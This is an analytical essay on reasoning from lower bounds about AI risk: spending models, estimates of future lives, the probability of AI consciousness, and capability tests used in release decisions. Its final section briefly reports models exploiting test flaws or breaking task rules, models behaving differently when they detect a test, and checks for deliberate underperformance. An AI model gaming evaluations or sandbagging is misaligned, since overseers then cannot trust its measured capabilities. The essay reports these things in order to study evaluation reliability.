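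The full model adds a formula for how spending reduces risk. Some of the risk remains no matter how much people spend, and the rest shrinks by a fixed proportion with each additional dollar.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of that risk that money can remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0 to 99% |
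| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With the baseline inputs, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. He then solves the model 10 million times, drawing each input at random from its range. The optimal share averages 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% is optimal in 65.1% of the runs, and spending nothing is optimal in 33.1%, mainly where the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. Jones gives future generations no weight in any of these results. When he adds one future generation the size of the present population, the average rises to 18.4%, and when he instead lets the risk go as high as 10%, the average is 20.7%.

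The 8.1% figure averages the choices of people who each know which inputs are correct. A real government has to pick one amount without knowing which are correct, so the average is not itself a recommendation.

### Ten years of costs

The baseline result conflicts with the value of life that Jones starts from. After adjusting for age and delay, he calculates that people would pay at most 60% of one year's income to eliminate all of the removable risk. Eliminating two-thirds of it is therefore worth at most 40% of one year's income, but in the baseline result people spend 15.8% of their income every year for ten years to do so, a total of about 160% of one year's income.

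This happens because the equation includes the safety bought by ten years of spending but subtracts only one year of lost consumption. Counting all ten years of cost reverses the baseline result. The first dollar spent then yields about 42 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend is zero. The simulations use the same equation, so their results of 8.1% and 65.1% are also too high. The quick calculation's 1.8% becomes 0.18% a year when spread over a decade.

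These figures come from the January 2025 draft. Jones words the claim about 1% of GDP more mildly in the abstract of the chapter published later that year, saying that spending that much each year "can be justified" in most of the cases he considered.

Large spending on AI safety may still be justified after the correction. Jones chose a risk of 1% as a relatively conservative figure, and the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that he cites were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With the baseline inputs and all ten years of cost, optimal spending in the model is zero if 1% is used as the best estimate, but 8.3% of GDP a year if 5% is used. The survey did not limit its questions to the next decade, so 5% may be too high for this purpose.

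### A floor under the harm is not a floor under spending

Counting only living people gives a lower bound on the harm from a catastrophe. If the other inputs are correct, it also gives a lower bound on optimal spending, because safety work is worth more when the potential loss is larger. But Jones's figures for how well spending works are guesses, and if they are too optimistic, optimal spending can be much lower than the estimate.

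The next table uses Jones's baseline risk of 1% and counts ten years of costs. The right-hand column adds one future generation, using his assumption that each newborn life is worth twice the remaining life of an average American today.

| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | Best yearly spending, living people only | Best yearly spending, with one future generation |
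|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 4.9% of GDP |
| 90% | 1.4% of GDP | 6.5% of GDP |
| 99% | 2.2% of GDP | 4.8% of GDP |

If mitigation is ineffective enough, the best amount to spend is zero, even when the analysis counts the extra generation. With that generation included, the best amount is lower at 99% effectiveness than at 90%, because when spending is very effective, a small amount removes most of the risk. So a lower bound on effectiveness does not give a lower bound on the best amount to spend either.

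Jones's formula also assumes that money spent on safety reduces risk. Nobody has measured how much of the risk from advanced AI a given budget removes, so his range for that input runs from none of it to almost all of it. Even a careful estimate of the number of deaths cannot make up for this uncertainty.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised a related problem as the paper's discussant. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, he called the paper "admirably bold" but questioned whether a society can choose its spending on safety separately from its pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. He put all American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP, so Jones's baseline would have the country spend about sixteen times as much on safety as on AI itself.

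He also doubted the comparison with Covid-19. The pandemic killed identifiable people and the cost of the response was fairly clear, whereas the danger from AI and the benefits of spending to reduce it are more speculative. He suggested that climate change is a more predictable threat than AI, and the United States spends only 0.6 to 1.2% of GDP on it. However, that is the amount voters have accepted, which may be less than the best amount.

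Lashkari listed reasons surveys of AI researchers can mislead about the size of the risk, including overconfidence and the wording of the questions. He quoted critics who think the best-known survey reflects the perspective of people already worried about extinction. If they are right, the survey's 5% is too high, and Jones's 1% might not be cautious.

Accounting for some of his other objections would raise the recommended spending. A planner who dislikes unknown probabilities might prepare for the worst plausible one, and human extinction may be worse than the sum of the individual deaths. Jones's model also includes only one decision, made at the start, while a real government will learn more about the danger as AI develops and can change its plans.

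### When the benefits of AI count too

Lashkari's point about separating safety from development matters most for measures that slow AI down. A research grant costs money but does not delay anything. A pause may delay medical advances that would save people who are alive now, and the calculation should include those lost years of life. Jones studied this trade-off in a 2024 paper and found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality.

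Bostrom makes the same trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which also counts only existing people. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough. His 97% threshold for launching immediately rather than never comes from this comparison.

His model can show how much safety a delay has to buy. Say the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Each year of waiting costs 2.5% of people their chance at a very long life, so a further year is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least

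0.025 × (1 − 0.10) − 0.0007 ≈ 2.2 percentage points.

In Shulman and Thornley's analysis, cutting catastrophe risk by 0.1 percentage points was enough to justify $400 billion of spending. In Bostrom's model, a one-year delay that achieved the same cut would harm living people far more than it helped them. Both analyses count only the living. The results differ because a delay uses up years of the same people's lives, and Bostrom assumes that those lives could become extremely long, with a yearly death rate of 0.0007 after a successful launch.

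Leaving out future generations also has a different effect here than in a calculation about safety research, where it removes only benefits and so gives a lower bound on the case for spending. In Bostrom's calculation, it removes both benefits and harms of launching. Future people might gain from superintelligence, but they would lose everything in a catastrophe, whereas a delay of a few years would barely affect most of them. Suppose humanity's future is equally valuable with or without superintelligence, and is worth as much as 14,000 extra years of life for each person now alive. Including that future lowers the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch, compared with never launching, from 97% to about 9%. Counting only the living can therefore overstate the case for launching soon.

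A high discount rate also has opposite effects in the two analyses. Shulman and Thornley used one because it shrinks the benefit of preventing a catastrophe ten years away. In Bostrom's model, it reduces the value of the centuries of life that a successful launch would bring. A 3% rate lowers the threshold for launching immediately from 97% to 44%, and assuming that life is twice as good after the launch raises it to 72%. Bostrom also finds that valuing each extra year less as life gets longer makes people more cautious about an early launch.

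Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, lists many ways an attempted pause could go wrong, and draws no policy conclusion from the models alone. When he assumes that safety work speeds up once researchers can study the finished system, many of the scenarios favour a short pause at that stage, usually of months or a few years.

An average over all living people also hides a conflict between their interests. Bostrom notes that the old and the ill have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy. Under the same formula, with a 10% risk, someone with ten years left to live gains from a year's delay only if it cuts the risk by about 9 percentage points, while a cut of 1.4 points is enough for someone with 60 years left.

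## Lower bounds on the value of future lives and of AI welfare

Analyses that count only living people leave out everyone who would have been born later. Many philosophers think those future lives make up most of the value that extinction would destroy. Nobody knows how many there would be, so advocates of reducing extinction risk argue from numbers that they consider too low. Philosophers who want AI welfare taken seriously do the same with the probability that AI systems are conscious. Readers can easily mistake either low number for an expected value.

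### Ten quadrillion lives

Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), supposes that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and that at least a billion people could live on it at a time. If each life lasts a hundred years, there is room for

10⁹ people × 10⁷ centuries = 10¹⁶ lives.

Bostrom calls 10¹⁶ future lives his most conservative estimate because it ignores space travel and minds that run on computers. On that estimate, cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is worth 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶, or 100 million lives. With computer minds included, he gets at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He concludes that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind.

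Bostrom discounts the larger figure by giving it only a 1% chance of being correct, but he doesn't discount 10¹⁶. He introduces 10¹⁶ as the number of people who could live, and two paragraphs later he says that the "expected loss" from a catastrophe is greater than 10¹⁶ lives. That follows only if humanity is certain to last the whole billion years once it has avoided the catastrophe.

The figure therefore rests on a conservative estimate of how many people the Earth could hold, but an optimistic one of how long they would survive. If exactly a billion people live on one planet for at most a billion years, there could be at most 10¹⁶ lives, so 10¹⁶ is an upper bound on the expected number in that scenario.

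The true expected number might still exceed 10¹⁶ because of the larger futures. A 1% chance of 10⁵² lives adds 10⁵⁰ to the expected number, and even a chance of one in 10³⁶ adds 10¹⁶. But readers could accept the cautious figure without believing in space colonies or digital minds, and an argument that relies on the larger futures loses this advantage.

### The figures that Greaves and MacAskill use

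In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of people's choices today is their effect on the far future. They give three direct estimates of the expected number of future lives.

| Estimate | Expected future lives | An assumption that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 10²⁴ | A one-in-a-trillion chance of filling the Milky Way |
| Low | 10¹⁸ | A one-in-a-billion chance of filling the Solar System |
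| Restricted | 10¹⁴ | Ten billion lives a century on Earth for a million years |

They think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴, because the largest possible futures contribute most of the average. A 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves the expected number, but a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way adds 10³². They give the two lower figures for readers who do not want the case to depend on tiny probabilities of speculative futures.

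The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper reaches 10¹⁴ another way, from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years with at least ten billion lives a century. It includes the probability of survival that Bostrom left out, so 10¹⁴ is a sound lower bound on the expected number of future lives for anyone who accepts the 0.1%. But that assumption is less cautious than it looks, because if the risk of extinction is the same in every century, it requires a risk of about one in 1.4 million per century.

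Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, write that the expected future population is enormous "even on conservative estimates". This depends on whether the estimates are conservative about survival as well as population.

### What a constant risk does to the total

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count as much as present ones, but disputes the arithmetic. One of his objections is that the calculations ignore background risk, meaning the risk of extinction from everything that a given measure does not address. Suppose that the total risk is 20% in every century, which is close to Ord's estimate of one in six for this one. The expected number of further centuries is then

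0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 0.8/0.2 = 4,

or about 4 × 10¹⁰ lives at 10 billion a century. The table shows how Thorstad's correction changes some of the published figures.

| Future | Published figure | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 1% | Risk of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Bostrom) | 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹² |
| Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 10¹³ |
| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |

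As Thorstad acknowledges, the bottom row is far too generous because it spreads the population evenly over time, as if people had already settled the galaxy.

Greaves and MacAskill apply their figures to AI safety. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and guess that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Each $100 then cuts the risk by 10⁻¹². They compare this with malaria bednets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100. The last row of the next table adds the case of a constant 20% risk per century, in which surviving this century means five centuries of life on average, counting this one.

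| Lives at stake | Lives saved per $100 of AI safety work |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ | 100 |
| 5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.05 |

With a constant 20% risk, AI safety goes from thousands of times better than bednets, even on the restricted estimate, to about twice as good. Whether AI safety beats bednets then depends on the guess about what $1 billion can achieve, for which Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence. But their 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe is deliberately low. At 5%, the median answer in the surveys they cite, the estimate with constant 20% risk rises to 2.5 lives, a hundred times better than bednets.

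### This century's risk and everyone else's

Thorstad also objects that Bostrom's cut of one millionth of a percentage point is larger than it sounds. To be worth 10⁸ lives, the cut has to apply to cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at any time in the next billion years. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century must fall to about two in a million, a hundred thousand times lower than 20%. Most of the generations that would have to keep the risk that low have not been born, and nobody alive today can make them do it.

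If the risk is cut only for this century and stays at 20% afterwards, the cut is worth 10⁻⁸ × (5 × 10¹⁰) = 500 lives. The eight billion people now alive account for about 80 of them.

These corrections can reverse a choice between causes. Thorstad re-examines a 2017 analysis by Millett and Snyder-Beattie of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its current level. If that risk is 2% a century and a population of ten billion would otherwise survive for another million years, each year of life saved costs about 13 cents. If the total risk is 20% a century and the spending reduces risk only in this century, Thorstad's model gives a cost of $250 per year of life. Global health charities can save a year of life for about $100, so a donor would then prefer them. A government that values a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars would still approve the biosecurity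 programme.

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) calculates that removing one percentage point of risk from this century is worth 0.05 centuries of human life if the risk is 20% in every century, but 0.5 centuries if it is 2%. A higher estimate of the risk therefore weakens the case for reducing it, because humanity would probably soon die of something else. People who exaggerate the risk in order to be cautious may be weakening their own case.

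### Room for people and people

Thorstad's third objection is that 10¹⁶ describes how many people the Earth could support, which is a poor guide to how many will be born. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries, and many demographers expect the world's population to start shrinking by about 2100. Thorstad cites Geruso and Spears, who project only 20 to 30 billion future lives in total, even without a catastrophe, if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman.

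Some people expect groups with many children to become a larger share of the population, or technology to make parenthood easier. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling quickly in those groups too, and that it has kept falling despite decades of access to washing machines and shorter working hours.

However, the 20 to 30 billion lives are a projection of current trends, and using that projection as an expected value would be an error in the opposite direction from Bostrom's. If there is a 1% chance that the population stays at ten billion lives a century for a million years, that chance alone adds 10¹² lives to the expected value, more than thirty times the projection. Thorstad leaves digital minds out of his population estimates, though he notes that their designers could program them to multiply, so they might come much closer than humans to filling the available room.

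Population growth matters even in futures that include space travel. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled a civilisation that spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, a programme to prevent extinction beats a comparable health programme if the extinction risk is below about 1.3% a century. When Thorstad assumes that settlers spend a thousand years building up each planet before moving on, the threshold falls to about 0.145%.

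### Whether the danger will pass

The main reply to Thorstad is that the risk will not stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations go through a "time of perils" after they invent the means to destroy themselves and before they learn to control it. If the risk then falls sharply, surviving this century is worth far more. *High risk, low reward* calculates, in centuries of human life, the value of lowering this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

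| Risk per century after the danger passes | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The reply succeeds if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Assuming ten billion lives a century, Bostrom's cut in risk would be worth 100 million lives only if the risk fell to about one in 1.25 million per century after two dangerous centuries.

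Thorstad examines several reasons to expect such a drop and finds none of them strong enough. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they do not explain how that would reduce the risk so much. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, which Thorstad thinks is among the best arguments. But in Aschenbrenner's model the danger grows with consumption, whereas most of the feared risks come from new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at only one in 10,000 this century.

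*High risk, low reward* sets aside the argument that AI could itself end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single system able to manage the other risks. An earlier version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), likewise rejects only the arguments that do not appeal to AI. Someone who thinks AI is both the largest danger and the most likely remedy can therefore accept most of what Thorstad says and still value the future very highly.

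A model with one fixed risk also leaves out uncertainty about the risk. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% a century, but gives a 1% chance to two centuries at that level followed by a risk of one in a million. That 1% chance adds 0.01 × 0.64 × 10⁶, or 6,400 centuries, to the expected length of the future. At ten billion lives a century, this is 6.4 × 10¹³ lives, close to Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. If the later risk is one in a thousand, the same 1% chance adds only about six centuries. So 4 × 10¹⁰ isn't a safe estimate of the expected number of lives either, because that number depends heavily on how low the risk might eventually go.

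Even if the future has a large expected value, we would still not know how much to spend on protecting it. Greaves and Tarsney point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism. These arguments leave open whether the far future would still dominate our decisions after society had invested heavily in it.

### A one in a thousand chance of consciousness

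The largest futures in Greaves and MacAskill's paper contain up to 10⁴⁵ digital minds, which add to a future's value only if they matter morally. In *Moral consideration for AI systems by 2030* (2023), Jeff Sebo and Robert Long ask whether some AI systems might matter within a few years. They argue that humans have a duty to give some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious (having subjective experiences), and that some AI systems will have such a chance by 2030.

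They count a chance of 0.1% or more as non-negligible, a high threshold chosen to favour sceptics. Philosophers who think people may ignore small risks generally set the threshold between one in 10,000 and one in ten quadrillion.

To show that the chance of a conscious AI system by 2030 can reach 0.1% even on unfavourable assumptions, Sebo and Long list ten conditions that consciousness might require. For each, they give sceptical estimates of the probability that it is necessary and the probability that no AI system will meet it by 2030. Multiplying the two gives the probability that the condition will prevent any AI system from being conscious by then.

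| Condition | Necessary | Unmet by 2030 | Not an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biological substrate or function | 80% | 100% | 20% |
| A body | 70% | 10% | 93% |
| Perception of objects in an environment | 70% | 10% | 93% |
| Self-awareness | 70% | 70% | 51% |
| Agency | 70% | 70% | 51% |
| A global workspace, which broadcasts information throughout the system | 70% | 70% | 51% |
| Representation of its own mental states | 70% | 70% | 51% |
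| Recurrent processing, or feedback loops | 70% | 80% | 44% |
| A model of its own attention | 50% | 75% | 62.5% |
| An "X factor", for anything overlooked | 75% | 90% | 32.5% |

Multiplying the last column gives the chance that nothing stands in the way:

0.20 × 0.93² × 0.51⁴ × 0.44 × 0.625 × 0.325 ≈ 0.00105, or about 0.1%.

The multiplication treats the conditions as independent, an assumption Sebo and Long say is very likely false (a later section deals with multiplied assumptions). They also say the inputs are not meant to be accurate. The table works as a break-even analysis, showing how sceptical someone can be before the duty no longer applies. Raising the first 80% to 81% is enough to put the result just below the threshold, and raising it to 99% lowers the result to about 0.005%.

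Sebo and Long think that such confidence is unreasonable when people understand consciousness so poorly. They see at most a 50% chance that consciousness needs functions that only living things can currently perform. If the first figure is 50% and the others stay the same, the result rises to 0.26%. They also see at least a one in a thousand chance that some much less demanding theory is true and that AI systems already satisfy it or soon will. One such theory holds that processing information is enough for consciousness.

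### From a threshold to a weight

If the premises hold, the bound is enough to show that AI companies and governments should consider the welfare of some AI systems. A higher probability would strengthen that conclusion.

A trade-off requires a best estimate of the probability. Suppose changing how a company runs its models would cost $1 million and would prevent harm worth $100 million if the models are conscious. The change is worthwhile if the chance of consciousness is above 1%. An analyst who uses 0.1% as the probability values the benefit at $100,000 and rejects the change, although Sebo and Long's own estimate is much higher than 0.1%.

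Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts when computer systems capable of subjective experience would exist. The experts' median estimates were a 20% chance by 2030 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that the survey may overrepresent people who think digital minds are especially likely or important. But even a tenth of the 2030 median is 2%. If that probability applied to the company's models, it would be twice what the change would need.

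Both the 20% and the 0.1% concern the probability that any conscious AI system will exist by 2030, and most systems could be much less likely to be conscious than the best candidate. So 0.1% may be far too low for the best candidate and too high for an ordinary chatbot.

The weight also depends on how much welfare a system could have and on whether a particular action affects it. Sebo and Long give the example of a being with a one in 40 chance of mattering morally, and an action with a one in 40 chance of harming it if it does. The chance of harm is one in 1,600, so someone using their threshold could ignore the action's effect on the being even though the being deserves consideration. In Caviola and Saad's survey, experts disagreed about whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative overall. A company might therefore not know whether running more copies of a system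 would help or harm those copies, even if it knew that they were conscious.

The choice of weight matters more when the numbers are large. If a billion copies of a system could each have as much welfare as a person, a weight of 0.001 makes them count as a million people, and a weight of 0.2 makes them count as 200 million. Presumably, either all of the copies are conscious or none are. A weight of 0.001 therefore means a 99.9% chance that a sacrifice for them helps nobody, and a 0.1% chance that it helps a billion beings.

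### Disputes over the premises

Consciousness may not be enough for moral standing. According to sentientism, a being matters morally only if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that consciousness does not logically entail moral standing, and treats the ability to have negative experiences as a separate condition for suffering. Sebo and Long's 0.105% is only just above their threshold. If there is more than about a 4% chance that a conscious AI system would have no good or bad experiences, the probability that it matters falls below that threshold.

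They reply that consciousness is probably the harder step, so AI systems able to have experiences could probably have good or bad ones. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) considers questions about AI consciousness intractable and proposes studying the good or bad quality of experience instead. If that approach works, a sentientist could rule out some systems without first deciding whether they are conscious.

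Other theories of moral standing would raise the probability. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a "realistic possibility" that some AI systems will soon be conscious or robustly agentic, and so might have interests of their own. *Artificial Persons* (2026) notes that they consider agency without consciousness a more controversial basis for moral standing.

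The neuroscientist Anil Seth challenges the premise about AI most directly. *Artificial Persons* summarises his 2025 argument that consciousness depends on the causal powers of biological mechanisms, so computation alone does not produce it. He worries less about AI suffering than about people wrongly crediting AI systems with moral standing. A reader convinced by Seth would put the first row of the table close to 100%, and the argument for a 0.1% chance would fail.

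Most researchers in the field do not seem that confident. In a survey of consciousness researchers by Francken and colleagues, about two-thirds said machines definitely or probably could be conscious, and *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) reports that only 12.2% favoured the contrary view. But the question was about what is possible in the future, which is a much weaker claim than consciousness by 2030.

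Mistakenly granting AI systems moral consideration would also do harm. People might sacrifice their own interests, or those of animals, for systems that have none, and giving AI systems more freedom could make them harder to control. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that experts are divided, and lists Bryson and Birhane and Van Dijk among those reluctant to grant moral consideration. Sebo and Long accept that these harms are real, but think that treating a conscious being as an object is generally worse than treating an object as a conscious being. They suggest giving less weight to beings that are less likely to be conscious. That requires estimating how likely each kind of being is to be conscious, and their table does not include such estimates.

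*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) is an early attempt to assess the evidence for consciousness probabilistically, in a way meant to allow comparisons between AI systems and biological species. Someone choosing between the interests of an AI system and those of an animal needs the same kind of estimate for both.

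## Capability tests as evidence for release decisions

A company about to release an AI model needs to know the most harm people could do with it. Much of the evidence comes from capability tests, in which evaluators give the model tasks and count how many it completes. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that it did not do so with the prompts, tools and computing time the evaluators supplied. Somebody with better ones may succeed later. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, while a claim that the model is safe to release needs an upper bound.

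Evaluators know that test results can understate what a model can do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that METR's time horizon paper treats its published numbers as reasonable lower bounds, because better elicitation can raise performance a great deal. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Much of it consists of building a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, stores its notes and lets it try again.

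Even the lower bound holds only if the model solved the tasks without cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test or broke the task's rules. If a model detects signs that it is being tested, its behaviour in the test is also a weaker guide to what it will do after release.

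### How far scores rise with more effort

Evaluators can look for an upper bound by giving a model more and more help until its scores stop rising. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this at the UK AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, testing six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted every task ten times with the same scaffold, and learned whether each answer was right in only five of the ten runs. It could submit up to 999 answers per run and use far more tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) than evaluators usually allow.

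The last column of the table divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the usual budget and the tested one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Tested budget, tokens | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
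| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench rose little because the budget grew by only a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems, and the gain was between one and two problems.

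The institute's earlier data on hacking show a similar pattern. On 71 exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. The models' maximum performance on those exercises is therefore unknown, so the scores cannot serve as an upper bound.

A score that has stopped rising may still rise with a different kind of help, so a plateau doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit either. On HealthBench, extra tokens made almost no difference, but letting models submit again raised the share of successful runs by 14 percentage points. That gain counts the best answer in each run, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one, so a patient or doctor would not get all of it. Someone attacking a computer system would probably get more of such a gain, because a successful attack is usually easy to recognise.

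The newest models generally reached the highest scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may understate their capabilities more than it understated those of their predecessors. McFadyen and colleagues also deliberately chose simple methods and describe their results as a lower bound on the capabilities such methods can draw out.

Better tools can also raise a model's scores after release. In the 72 runs of *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models built scaffolds for weaker models to use on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs and goals. The gains were large and reliable, and brought the weaker models closer to much stronger ones. An upper bound that was correct at release could therefore become too low once people use a newer, stronger model to improve the old one's scaffold. If that happens, the company can still restrict a model that runs on its own servers,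 but it can't recall one that people have downloaded.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, suggests, however, that success rises more and more slowly as scaffolds grow more complex. It cites a deliberately minimal scaffold that reportedly solved about 74% of a well-known set of programming tasks. If the pattern is general, evaluators with a good scaffold have already found most of the gain, but the study offers it only as a hypothesis to test. It also cites an experiment in which long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 percentage points and tools raised it by 3.3, while changing the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) on its own lowered it by 2.3. Evaluators who tried only new prompts would have concluded that the model could not score higher.

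### Safety margins and expert judgement

Evaluators who can't measure the most a model can do can set the release threshold below the level they consider dangerous. Suppose a company thinks a model would be dangerous if it could complete 60% of some set of tasks, and decides not to release any model that scores above 40%. This margin is large enough if better elicitation would raise a model's score by less than a factor of 1.5.

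Whether a margin of 1.5 is enough depends on the task. In the UK experiment, letting models resubmit multiplied their scores by 1.11 on FrontierMath, 1.19 on TerminalBench, 1.27 on SWE-Bench Pro, 1.40 on HealthBench and 1.71 on Humanity's Last Exam. A factor of 1.5 covers the first four. On Humanity's Last Exam, a model that passed the company's test with 39% would reach 67%, and the multiplier rose to 2.03 when the model learned whether its answers were right. These figures leave out gains from better tools. A margin is an estimate of how much elicitation will improve, and past improvements may understate future ones if newer models benefit more from extra computing.

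Equal margins in time horizon can also take different amounts of improvement to close. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A tenfold margin that starts at 3 minutes could disappear after a modest improvement.

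The remaining method is to ask experts to judge how much the tests have missed. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it sent the company an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading, and an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. A developer knows things about its model that an outsider can't discover by testing. But it also wants to release the model, and the conclusion depends on its answers being accurate.

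Readers often cannot check such a judgement. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. A decision-maker therefore has to rely on METR's record and independence, and cannot derive a different estimate from the same facts.

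### What a time horizon measures

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of people's successful attempts. METR runs the model six times on each task, and the curve it fits to the results is logistic. One can write it as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

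Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half. The horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the model runs, since models usually finish much faster than people.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a new suite with longer tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. With β set at 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, a model with a 27-hour horizon has these chances:

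| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 33 minutes | 98% |
| 6 hours 45 minutes | 80% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 243 hours | 10% |

The relevant row depends on the use. An employer who needs 98% reliability can delegate only half-hour tasks. An attacker who can try repeatedly and needs only one success may care about the 10% row, so the 50% horizon doesn't limit the tasks a model could help someone complete. But repetition doesn't always help. Of the tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

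Several features of the method make a time horizon too high or too low as a guide to real work. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated the effect of failed human attempts. The sizes of the other effects in the table come from a METR (2026) note on the method's limits, written by one of the method's main authors.

| Feature | Effect on the horizon | Size |
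|---|---|---|
| The people METR times are new to the task, and regular staff would be faster | Too high | Not measured |
| Tasks are tidy, and a program can score them | Too high | Not measured |
| Most tasks are software or research work | Too high for computer use that relies on vision | 40 to 100 times |
| The human times leave out failed attempts | Too low | 28 to 47% |
| The geometric mean gives less weight to slow attempts than an ordinary average | Too low | About 25% |
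| Better scaffolds or larger budgets might help the model | Too low | Varies by task |

The largest known distortion makes horizons too high, and comparisons with real work also suggest that they are too high. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America reports that METR staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found that none of six models met the standard the group expects of its employees, although two of them lead its general capability index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam criticises the extrapolations,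 not METR's own measurements. So a horizon can be a lower bound on what a model could do with tidy software tasks and still overstate what it would achieve in a real workplace.

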